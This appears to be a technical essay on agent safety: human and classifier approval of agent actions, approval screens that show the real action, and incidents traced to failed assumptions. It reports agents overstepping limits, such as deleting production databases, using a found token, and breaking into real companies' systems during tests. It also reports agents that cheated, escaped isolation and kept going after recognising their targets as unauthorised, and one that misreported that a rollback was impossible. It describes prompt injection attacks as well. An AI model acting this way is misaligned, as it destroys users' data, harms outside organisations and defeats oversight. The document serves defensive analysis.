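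In tests by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch, and the test provides little evidence of how good it is as an approver. Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop, in which a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a tool that secretly steals data.

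A hijacked agent can also keep trying after a refusal until one attempt gets past the classifier. Auto mode limits this by handing over to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. That person then sees an unusual request at an unexpected moment. This may be a better use of a reviewer than a steady stream of harmless prompts, but nobody seems to have measured whether it is.

Classifiers are easy to test, which is an advantage for someone judging a guarantee. The shop can run thousands of test refunds through one overnight, and it won't tire or learn to recognise tests, as human reviewers might. If the shop uses the same requests it seeds into the reviewers' queue, it can fill in its own two-by-two table and see whether its people catch anything the classifier misses. It should repeat the run whenever the vendor changes the model.

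## Checking that the approval screen shows the real action

A catch rate depends on what reviewers can see as well as on how carefully they read. Suppose the refund agent's pending call pays $5,000 into a stranger's account, but the approval screen shows the model's own summary, "refund $50 for a broken cup". Even an alert reviewer with plenty of time will approve the call because nothing on the screen looks wrong, so shorter queues and better training won't help.

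Kodathala and colleagues tested this using 15 language models, which don't get tired, as approvers. They gave the models 23 harmful requests, once with only the agent's description of the action and once with a card that trusted software had generated from the call itself. The models refused 30% of the requests when they saw the description and 98% when they saw the card. In one request, the agent tried to email a report to the user's boss, as asked, but added a hidden second recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description, which left out the second recipient, and refused it when they saw the card, which listed both.

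The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, while the description led them to refuse none. Most of these refusals happened because the test messages contained placeholder text instead of real content. Without them, the rate would have been about 2%. The study had no human approvers, so it shows how much information a description can leave out but doesn't show how many people would use the card.

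### What you see is what you sign

People who sign documents on a computer have long had this problem. The principle "what you see is what you sign" requires the display to match the data being signed. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes how banks and makers of hardware wallets (small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys) apply it. A protected chip sends the transaction details straight to a trusted screen, bypassing the computer, which an attacker may control. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European rules for remote payments have a similar aim. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the payer's authentication code.

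Attackers robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 after staff relied on a false display. The staff thought they were approving a routine transfer out of a cold wallet, which an exchange keeps offline for safety. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, their screens showed what looked like a legitimate transaction with the intended destination. They were actually signing a different transaction, which let the attackers empty the wallet. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then.

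The wallet required approval from at least three people, but they all relied on the same software to display the transaction. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that investigators traced the attack to a developer's computer at the company that supplied this software. Requiring more approvers adds little protection if they all read the same false screen.

The signatures were valid. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* cites the chief executive's account that the web page displayed a legitimate transaction while different data went to the hardware signing device. A check that the executed transaction matched the signed one would therefore have passed.

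### Consent Integrity

Weng adapts the principle to agents and calls the result Consent Integrity. Let A be the action that will run and R(A) what the approver sees. The definition has four conditions:

1. Truthful rendering: a trusted program outside the agent, the mediator, computes R(A) from A itself and not from anything the agent wrote about it.
2. Faithfulness: R(A) includes every security-relevant fact about A, such as where it sends data, whether it runs downloaded code and what it permanently destroys.
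3. Trusted path: the agent can't draw on the approval screen, cover part of it or answer the prompt itself.
4. Binding: no other action can run under the approval given for R(A).

At Bybit, condition 4 held but condition 1 failed. Condition 3 fails whenever an agent asks for approval in a chat window or terminal that it can write to.

Faithfulness is the hardest condition to meet. A wallet transaction is easy to describe once software has decoded it, but a coding agent's action reaches the operating system as a low-level event, such as starting a program, writing bytes or connecting to an address. The program may be a script whose effects depend on other files, or the command may be encoded so that nobody can read it directly. The mediator has to turn this into something a person can judge, such as "this runs code downloaded from the internet", and no analyser can do that for every program.

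Weng therefore defines a weaker guarantee, relative to a particular analyser D. The screen must show every security-relevant fact that D can soundly extract, and must mark any action that D can't classify as "uninspectable". A harmful action may then appear as "effects unknown" but should never appear as safe. Anyone who relies on this guarantee still has to assume that D never classifies a harmful action as harmless.

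Weng tested that assumption on two public collections of commands written by other people. One contains 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype flagged a specific danger in 405 of them, marked 792 as uninspectable and passed 133 (10%) as harmless, all of which used programs on its list of trusted tools. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype marked 87% of these as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on the trusted list, and let only about 4% run without a prompt.

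Shortening the trusted list would let fewer harmful commands pass as safe, but an even larger share of normal ones would appear as "unknown". At 87%, the warning already gives a reviewer almost no information, and people would probably start approving it by habit. The prototype also covers only part of the definition, the analyser and the binding. Weng assumes that the trusted path exists and that every action passes through the mediator. The prototype has not run with a live agent.

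The shop's task is easier because a call to its refund tool has a few named fields, which makes it more like a wallet transaction than a shell command. Web forms are similar. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval card built for agents that use a web browser. The card takes the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit and ignores the label on the button. One test page had a button marked "Save draft" that sent a bank transfer.

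Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without a prompt, in 72% with a prompt based on the button's label, and in none with the card. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the card as without it. But the approver was a program written to refuse every action that the card flagged as high-risk. The trials therefore show that the system detected the attacks in a suite of 24 scenarios, but they did not test whether people would heed the warnings.

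### Four checks for an approval screen

The shop can check its own approval screen in this order:

1. Trusted code generates the display from the parsed call that the scaffold will execute. To test this, change the model's summary and confirm that the details of the action stay the same. Then change each field of the call in turn and confirm that the display changes.
2. The approval covers only that call, works once and expires. Try to use it for another refund, to use it twice, and to use it after the deadline.
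3. Any change to the call voids the approval. Alter each argument after approval and confirm that nothing runs.
4. The display marks effects that the scaffold couldn't analyse as unknown. Submit a call to a tool that has no specification, and confirm that it doesn't look safe.

The approval screen should show every argument of the call. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, a card that showed only the payee and the amount let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% for a full card. Different calls should also never produce the same screen. When the researchers tested the MCP feature that lets a server ask the user a question, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical prompts, because the server wrote the text. MCP's specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode.

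The model's explanation can undo the benefit of a good card. A simulated approver that believed any explanation on the screen let through 54% of attacks with the full card, as many as with the agent's description alone. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. The explanation didn't noticeably affect the 15 language models, and the study doesn't show how people would react. The shop can avoid this risk by replacing the explanation with the customer's message, clearly marked as the customer's words.

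A reviewer needs more information than the call contains. Whether a $450 refund is reasonable depends partly on s, the amount already repaid on the order, so the screen should show s too. This amount comes from the order record, which may be out of date, so the reviewer's decision also depends on A3 (the recorded order state is current). If s changes while the request is waiting, the approval should lapse even though the call hasn't changed. An expiry time gives some protection against changes that the scaffold doesn't detect.

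The fourth check is for hidden effects, such as those of the script in Wang's project. Wang writes the effects of a call c as E(c, σ), where σ is the state of the computer when the call runs. A card computed from c alone can't show effects that depend on σ, but it can warn that the command may start other programs with unknown effects.

Kodathala and colleagues also tried moving the card to the user's phone, and found no measurable benefit over a trusted card on the agent's own computer. But they didn't tamper with that computer's display in any of their experiments, so the result is weak evidence about attacks like the one on Bybit. Using a phone also leaves some risk, because the phone signs the approval without showing what it is signing. A dishonest approval page could therefore display one action and obtain a signature for another. Their proof explicitly assumes that the page is honest.

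### Approving actions, plans or data

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most production agents that ask for approval do so one command or call at a time. The reviewer can see the exact arguments, but gets many requests and may not notice how they fit together. For example, three $150 refunds to the same customer may each look reasonable on its own.

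A reviewer can see all the steps of a plan together and approve them with one decision. But the plan "look up the order and refund the customer" doesn't give an amount, so the approval can't be tied to an exact call. A plan to pay $30 on each of 40 listed orders after a product recall is much safer to approve, because the shop already knows every call and can void the approval if any of them changes.

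An approver can also allow similar actions within limits. The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues can turn an approved call into a permission that fixes the recipient, caps the amount and the number of uses, and expires. In one simulated attack, the agent tried to extend an approval to a new recipient. Offering these permissions cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero with a fairly attentive approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% with a careless one, because one careless approval also covered later uses. The simulated approvers' error rates are assumptions, but the risk applies to any approval that covers more than one action.

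#### PRUDENTIA

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of approval requests by letting people approve data as well as actions. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted. The planning model can leave untrusted text hidden or read it. Once it has read such text, its later decisions count as untrusted, and a person has to approve each consequential call.

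Suppose an email lists ten tasks. If the agent just reads the email, the user gets ten approval requests. PRUDENTIA can instead prompt the user to endorse the email, which relabels it as trusted, and then carry out all ten tasks without prompting again. PRUDENTIA also has the labels and policies in advance, so it can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily, or read it without endorsement if no consequential call will follow.

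The table shows how many approval requests each design needed on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that may encounter prompt injection. Each figure is the total over the tasks the agent completed, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Approve every consequential call | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
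| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

Kolluri and colleagues highlight a 1.9-fold reduction in approval requests compared with FIDES, using o4-mini, and a 2.9-fold reduction compared with approving every consequential call, using o3-mini. With GPT-5, the reductions reported in their appendix are 5.7-fold and 7.1-fold. But with GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed three times as many requests as FIDES. Requests on failed tasks don't count, and PRUDENTIA completed more tasks (61% compared with 56%), but that explains only a small part of the difference. The reduction therefore depends heavily on how well the model plans.

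Like FIDES, PRUDENTIA requires correct labels and policies for its security guarantee, and it assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. A wrong label could let a harmful call run without an approval request, in which case even a perfect approval screen would not help. Kolluri and colleagues also report that no attack can succeed in their AgentDojo tests, but this result depends partly on their assumption that people reject every harmful call they see. None of the experiments on human reviewers came close to that catch rate.

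Endorsing data can be riskier than approving an action. If the user endorses an email that contains a hidden instruction, the agent can follow that instruction without asking again. The approval screen would have to show all of the email's text, including any hidden by formatting, and the user would have to judge whether the agent could safely obey all of it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of that screen to future work.

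Endorsement would usually be a mistake for the refund agent because it would treat the customer's message as trusted instructions. Labels also cannot replace the approval of refunds above $500. If the labels are right, a call that passes the check was not influenced by untrusted data, but the model may still have chosen the wrong amount.

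## Tracing agent accidents to the assumption that failed

When an accident happens despite a theorem, someone has to work out from the events which of the theorem's assumptions failed. None of the operators in the five accidents below claimed to have a proof, but they relied on informal promises, such as "the agent can't touch production", that depended on the same kinds of assumption. The accidents therefore show how such assumptions fail in practice, and whether a verified scaffold would have made any difference.

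### Four steps

1. Fix the timeline from first-hand accounts, meaning logs and statements by the people who ran the agent or the affected service.
2. Write down the guarantee the operators relied on, as a sentence that is either true or false at any given moment.
3. Find the first point where the world departed from that guarantee, or from something it needed.
4. Ask whether a proof of the scaffold would have covered that point.

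The first departure from the guarantee's assumptions often comes long before the harm. Suppose an engineer at the refund agent's shop gives the retry code a direct route to the payment tool on Monday. The guarantee stops applying that day, but the accident doesn't happen until Friday, when a customer receives $800 instead of $400.

A verified scaffold would have prevented the accident if its proof ruled out the step that went wrong, but not if the proof assumed that step would go right. Sometimes the guarantee is stated only in the prompt, so there is no code to verify.

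First-hand accounts need care because they change. The post in which OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, on 21 July, has updates from 29 July and 26 August. An agent's own explanation is even weaker evidence. In a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, one commenter argued that a model asked why it did something only imitates how a person might answer. Another replied that the model can at least read the record of the session, and faster than a person can. Both points seem right to me, so an agent's explanation is a reasonable guide to which log entries to read first, but it can't replace them.

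Hindsight distorts step 3. Once you know how an accident ended, the warning signs stand out from the hundreds of similar signs that led to nothing. A fairer test is what somebody could have checked that day, and whether they had a reason to.

An assumption contributed to an accident if the accident would not have happened had the assumption been true. Usually several assumptions meet this test, not only the first to fail. Accidents can be classified by the first assumption that failed, but the most useful repair may be to a different one.

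### A folder that was never created

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta tried out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, Gupta, a product manager at a security company, asked the agent to move the files of a coding project. According to his report, as summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a command to create a folder failed, the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and the moves that followed overwrote all but one of the files.

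The files were probably overwritten because the destination folder didn't exist. In that case, a move command can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file, so every file gets the same name and replaces the one before it. This explanation is plausible but not established. Gupta published a log of the session, but he wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and had produced his technical analysis with the help of AI.

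He relied on the guarantee that moving files doesn't destroy them. This guarantee needs a tool specification in which each command either does what it was asked or reports a failure that something then acts on. The specification was first violated when the command to create a folder didn't create one. Google's *Gemini CLI Deep-Dive*, an undated guide that may describe a later version, explains that the program captures each command's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, but leaves the model to check it. The fault may also have been in the scaffold, since a commenter in the thread had used coding tools that sometimes didn't report failed commands to the model.

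Google's guide also describes showing the user each command before it runs. That would have given Gupta little protection, because a command to move a file into a folder looks harmless. The danger came from the state of the disk, which the command didn't show.

A proof that every command was displayed before it ran would have held throughout the accident. To protect the files, engineers would have to state the property in terms of files and specify what a move does when its destination is missing. The gate could then refuse any move unless the destination folder exists and contains no file of the same name. Plain code can check that rule, so a proof could have ruled out this loss if the specification described the move command correctly. As with the refund that timed out, the specification omitted an outcome that the tool could produce.

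### A freeze with nothing to enforce it

The same month, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the agent deleted the entire database anyway. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

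The guarantee was "nothing changes during the freeze". None of these accounts mentions any code that enforced it. The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the model, and scaffold proofs don't assume that the model follows instructions. The accident is better explained by a missing control. Calling it a hidden assumption would wrongly suggest that a careful reader could have found it in a proof and tested it.

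Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit started rolling out automatic separation of its development and production databases only after the accident, so there was apparently no barrier that could have failed, even if one could describe the cause as a false assumption that development work stays away from production. Masad also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan, which lets users stop changes without relying on the model to follow an earlier request.

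No component enforced the freeze, so there was nothing for a proof to cover. An engineer who tried to prove that the freeze would hold would have noticed this quickly. If Replit had written a gate that refuses every change during a freeze, the induction for the $500 rule would have worked for the freeze too.

### A token that could delete production

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database. The case is worth examining in detail because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, have published accounts of the incident, which is unusual.

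*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an accident at PocketOS, the company Crane founded. His agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file it found an access token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains, and it used the token to delete a volume that held production data. This took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping to rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

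Railway's side comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the deletion and the token, but corrects the ending, because Railway had since recovered all the data. Three of Crane's assumptions can be compared with this account:

- The token could only manage domains. In fact it gave access to everything in the account. Crane writes that every Railway token worked this way, whereas Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and says the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.
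- Deleting production data would require confirmation. On Railway's website, a user could undo a deletion for 48 hours. Through the programming interface that the agent used, deletion was immediate.
- Backups would survive the deletion. Crane believed that they had gone too, and Railway's documentation supported him. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

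The two men disagree less about tokens than it seems. Apart from a scheme for third-party apps, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a script can act but not which operations it can perform there. A token for one project would have kept the agent out of other projects, but someone who needed to manage production domains might still have had a token that could delete production data.

Crane relied on the promise that work in staging can't harm production. The first departure from that promise came when a token was created with authority over the whole account. PocketOS then stored the token where the agent could read it. In the terms used for environment models, the agent had broader credentials than its task required. A proof that the agent's Railway tools act only on staging would have been correct, but it would not have covered the agent's request, which was sent from the command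 line. A proof about the whole scaffold would have had to assume that no credential the agent could access was able to affect production. Attempting forbidden operations on a test volume with the agent's own access might have shown that this assumption was false.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. In its written confession, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but the classification doesn't depend on it, because Railway confirmed the token's authority.

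The Daily WTF puts more of the responsibility on PocketOS. It argues that Cursor asks for approval before using a third party's tools, but that users turn this protection off by adding the tools to a list of permitted ones. This is a fair warning about standing permissions, but it may not apply here, because the agent used Railway's interface directly and Crane doesn't say in the post whether anyone approved the command or had allowed such commands in advance.

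Crane is right that rules in a prompt can't enforce anything. His project rules and Cursor's instructions both told the agent not to take this kind of action. But a narrower token, a delay before deletion or a careful reviewer would each have prevented the outage or made it much shorter. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, confirms that deletions through the API now take 48 hours to become final. This change does not address the first departure, but it protects customers who still choose the wrong token.

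### A network that two companies thought was closed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run with an outside partner, Irregular, to measure how well models could break into practice computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt told the model that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew.

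On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic began searching its old test records and stopped all tests of that kind. Among 141,006 runs, it found six, the earliest from April, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In four of the six, a model reached the same company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another, software the model had published ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, a model compromised one company's public application.

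The guarantee was that nothing the model did could affect a real system. The first failure was in the network configuration, which was wrong before the model had produced any output. A proof about the scaffold would have assumed a closed network, as designs that isolate the agent generally do, and would not have applied to a machine with an open one. Listing that assumption would have helped more than proving anything from it, because an engineer could have tested it by trying to reach an outside server from inside the test machine by every available route. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

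The false assumption did more damage because it was also in the prompt. If a model has been told that it has no internet access and then finds a real company, it has some reason to think the company is part of the exercise. Anthropic adds that these tests often include realistic details, so it is easy in hindsight to expect the model to have known better.

That excuse applies to only some of the models' behaviour. In all four runs against the first company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but didn't stop. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing that it wasn't. An internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had got in. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave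 as its developers intend. Anthropic has an interest in that reading, but the open network supports it as an account of how the accidents began. The model's behaviour also contributed to the harm in the first incident, since stopping when it recognised that the target was real would have limited the damage. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents in different tests can't show that newer models handle such situations better.

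Anthropic's fixes apply more to its testing setup than to the model. It is expanding its continuous monitoring of test records, improving its tools for investigating them, and checking its vendors more rigorously. It also plans more training against the persistence that Mythos 5 showed.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was also testing how well its models could break into computers when these models compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran on isolated machines without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The work required some software packages, so an internal package service fetched them from the internet and passed them on.

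Agents in separate runs were supposed to work alone, and most were not supposed to reach the internet. Both promises depended on that service delivering packages and doing nothing else. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents begin to leave each other notes on the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an OpenAI team notices notes and forbidden internet access |
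| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a test in which agents are using the service as a message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The service fails; responders find that agents had taken control of it, revoke their credentials and block known weaknesses |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes; a day later, agents are back on the internet and have a new message board |
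| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach, and it discloses this |

Hugging Face had detected the attack itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company published its own disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Agents had run code on 41 of its production workers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

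The promise that agents in different runs would work separately failed first, in May, about two months before the breach. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the package service with write access, so they could leave notes there without exploiting a security flaw. The promise didn't account for this use of the service. By 26 May, the promise about the internet had failed too.

In early July, the responders fixed the weaknesses they had found but kept the service between the agents and the internet, so the setup still depended on the same assumption, which failed again two days after the last fix. After the breach, OpenAI removed the service from that environment.

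The agents got out through the package service, so a proof that all outside traffic passed through it would not have prevented any of this. The proof would also have needed a specification of what the service could be made to do, and the service had flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer knew about.

#### Why the agents tried to get out

The false assumption explains how the agents could leave their test machines, but not why they tried so hard to leave. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the incident to the models, which were trying to cheat by finding the answers elsewhere. Similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training had rewarded it.

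The tests also gave the agents little reason to give up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but continued.

If a theorem holds for any model output, the model's behaviour can't be one of its failed assumptions. But for someone deciding what to repair, that behaviour explains at least as much of the accident as the package service does. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The reduction is large, but it is a measured change in a tendency, so it can't replace isolation in a proof.

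#### Three readings of one report

CyberScoop reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that OpenAI missed or didn't act on, while the title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) identifies the response as the failure. The timeline is consistent with all three accounts, because less cheating, an earlier stop or a properly closed network could each have prevented the breach.

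The decision of 27 June is the hardest to judge fairly. The alert was about one machine probing others, which is not surprising during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". It also says the leaders of the July response didn't know how significant the message board was.

The responders in June had already found agents using the package service to communicate. If they had had a list of guarantees that included "agents in separate runs can't communicate", they could have seen without hindsight that this one was false. Writing guarantees down before an accident gives the people on call something to compare an alert with. OpenAI recommends continuing to use test agents to try to break such guarantees, because systems change and a guarantee that held last month may no longer hold.

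### Why published accidents give no failure rates

Estimating how often an assumption fails requires counting both its failures and the occasions on which it could have failed. Nobody has published how many people moved files with Gemini CLI without losing any, or how many agents had access to a token with excessive permissions without causing data loss.

Of these accounts, only Anthropic's review has a usable count. A model broke into a real system in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from one scenario, so they are closer to three independent events than to six. The count also leaves out runs in which the network was open by mistake but no model broke into a real system. A shop could not use this rate to estimate how often its payment provider will pay twice.

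Many accidents also never become public. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic looked for them only because OpenAI had disclosed something similar. The AI Incident Database lists a single press report for the Gemini CLI accident. Lemkin and Crane both told their stories on social media, where a less prominent user's complaint might have gone unread. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly points out that the two laboratories' disclosures, made nine days apart, don't establish a pattern across the industry.

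Published cases can't show which assumptions fail most often, because some kinds of accident are more likely to become public than others. Suppose that careless approvals cause 100 accidents and overly broad credentials cause 10. If 1% of the first group and 50% of the second become public, readers will see one careless approval and five broad credentials, and will wrongly conclude that broad credentials cause more accidents. None of the five cases here has evidence pointing to a careless approval or to two programs that read a call differently. Both causes may be hard to see from outside. After a careless approval, the log shows that a person agreed, and that person has little reason to publicise it.

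The table lists the earliest failed assumption in each case, or the missing control where that is the better explanation.

| Case | Failed assumption or missing control | Evidence | Would a scaffold proof have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Tool: a command that creates a folder either works or reports a failure that something acts on | The user's log and his AI-assisted analysis; the mechanism is likely but unconfirmed | Yes, if it covered the files themselves and specified a move to a missing folder |
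| Replit, July 2025 | Missing control: no known code enforced the freeze or kept development away from production | Posts by the customer and the chief executive | Not for the system as built; a gate that enforced the freeze would have been easy to verify |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Environment: no credential within the agent's reach could affect production | Crane and Abdelwahab, who agree on the deletion and the token | No, it would have assumed that credentials were narrow enough |
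| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Environment: the test machines had no internet access | Anthropic's review of its own records | No, it would have assumed a closed network |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Environment: the package service only delivered packages; model behaviour explains at least as much | OpenAI's technical report; Hugging Face's separate disclosure of the breach | No, it would have assumed that the service kept agents isolated |

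## Estimating the risk that lies outside the proof

Accident reports show which assumptions can fail but not how often. To decide whether to let its refund agent pay people, the shop needs an estimate of the residual risk, the probability of harm that remains once the proof is accepted as correct. The proof helps with this estimate because it limits the ways harm can happen.

### Adding up the assumptions

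Let H be the event that a refund request ends in a harm that the property P rules out, and let F1 to Fn be the events that assumptions A1 to An are false on that run. If the proof is correct, H can happen only when at least one assumption has failed:

> Pr(H) ≤ Pr(F1 or F2 or … or Fn) ≤ Pr(F1) + Pr(F2) + … + Pr(Fn)

The second step holds because adding the probabilities counts a run twice if two assumptions fail on it. The sum may be too high but can't be too low, whether or not the failures are related.

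The figures in this table are invented.

| Assumption | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|
| A1: the payment tool pays the stated amount | 20 |
| A2: the gate and the tool read the same amount | 1 |
| A3: the recorded order state is current | 50 |
| A4: a person read each approved request and decided to pay it | 200 |
| No refund reaches the tool without passing through the gate | 4 |

They add up to 275, so at most about one request in 364 ends in harm of this kind. Even rough figures can help the shop decide where to spend its money. A perfect parser would lower the total by less than half a percent, while halving the number of careless approvals would lower it by more than a third.

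The bound is often far too pessimistic, because a failed assumption usually does no harm. If a reviewer approves a request without reading it, the request is probably genuine anyway. The shop can allow for this by multiplying each term by the chance that harm follows:

> Pr(H) ≤ Pr(F1)·Pr(H | F1) + … + Pr(Fn)·Pr(H | Fn)

If one careless approval in 100 lets a bad refund through, the term for A4 falls from 200 to 2. Stale order records could then be the bigger problem. But that fraction is hard to estimate, and an attacker will try to push it towards 1.

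The sum is a bound only if the table lists every assumption. If nobody thought to list the assumption that the order number belongs to the customer who is writing, the sum leaves out the risk that it doesn't.

Harms that P doesn't mention, such as a hijacked agent paying out $499 on every order, have no row either. The full bound therefore needs one more term:

> Pr(any harm) ≤ Pr(F1) + … + Pr(Fn) + Pr(harm while P holds)

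The proof does not help estimate that last term. If the proof itself might be wrong, the estimate also needs a term for that probability.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose the shop has two safeguards, and each misses one dangerous request in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss only one dangerous request in a million, but misses usually aren't independent.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes experiments in which separately developed programs for the same job did not fail independently. The reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of dangerous requests are well disguised, and each of two safeguards misses 10% of those and none of the rest. Each safeguard then misses one dangerous request in 1,000. Even if their errors on the disguised requests are independent, both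 safeguards miss the same one dangerous request in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of one in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

In general, if pA and pB are the two overall miss rates,

> Pr(both miss) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are each safeguard's chance of missing a particular request. The covariance is positive when the same requests tend to be hard for both.

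### An illustrative month

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which five are dangerous and reach review. That base rate is invented, because nobody has published a real one. The catch rates, 13.6% for people and 89% for the classifier, come from Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, which Willison summarised.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions that pass per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
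| Person | 5 × 0.864 ≈ 4.3 | about 52 |
| Classifier | 5 × 0.11 = 0.55 | about 6.6 |

The classifier misses an average of 0.55 dangerous actions a month. If the misses are independent, it lets at least one through in 44% of months (1 − 0.89^5). With the person, at least one is practically certain to get through in any given month.

The totals are proportional to the invented figure of five dangerous actions a month, so with 50 a month both rows would be ten times larger. The ratio between the rows, about eight to one, doesn't depend on that figure, but it does depend on whether the shop's dangerous actions resemble the ones in the experiment.

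The same calculation can estimate how much a proof would reduce the risk. Suppose a proved rule, such as a cap on amounts, blocked four of the five dangerous actions before review. The person would then let through about 0.86 dangerous actions a month and the classifier about 0.11. If the rule's assumptions held, it would reduce the risk fivefold, as much as cutting the reviewer's miss rate by four-fifths.

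### What a clean test record supports

The shop could estimate some of these probabilities by testing. Suppose it runs n trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In the main test of ShellPlan, none of 348 admitted commands had a forbidden effect beyond the stated exceptions. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.86% for the rate of such effects. Li's figure of 1.1% is slightly higher, probably because Li used a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

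Even with a perfect test score, an upper limit of 0.86% allows for as many as 86 forbidden effects a month at 10,000 actions a month. The commands also came from only 60 recorded runs, and commands from the same run tend to be alike. If we count runs instead, zero failures in 60 supports only the claim that fewer than about 5% of runs contain a forbidden effect.

The shop would need about 30,000 clean trials to support a limit of one in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider testing feasible down to roughly that level if the tests have the same mix of inputs as real operation and the method for deciding whether each trial passed is sound.

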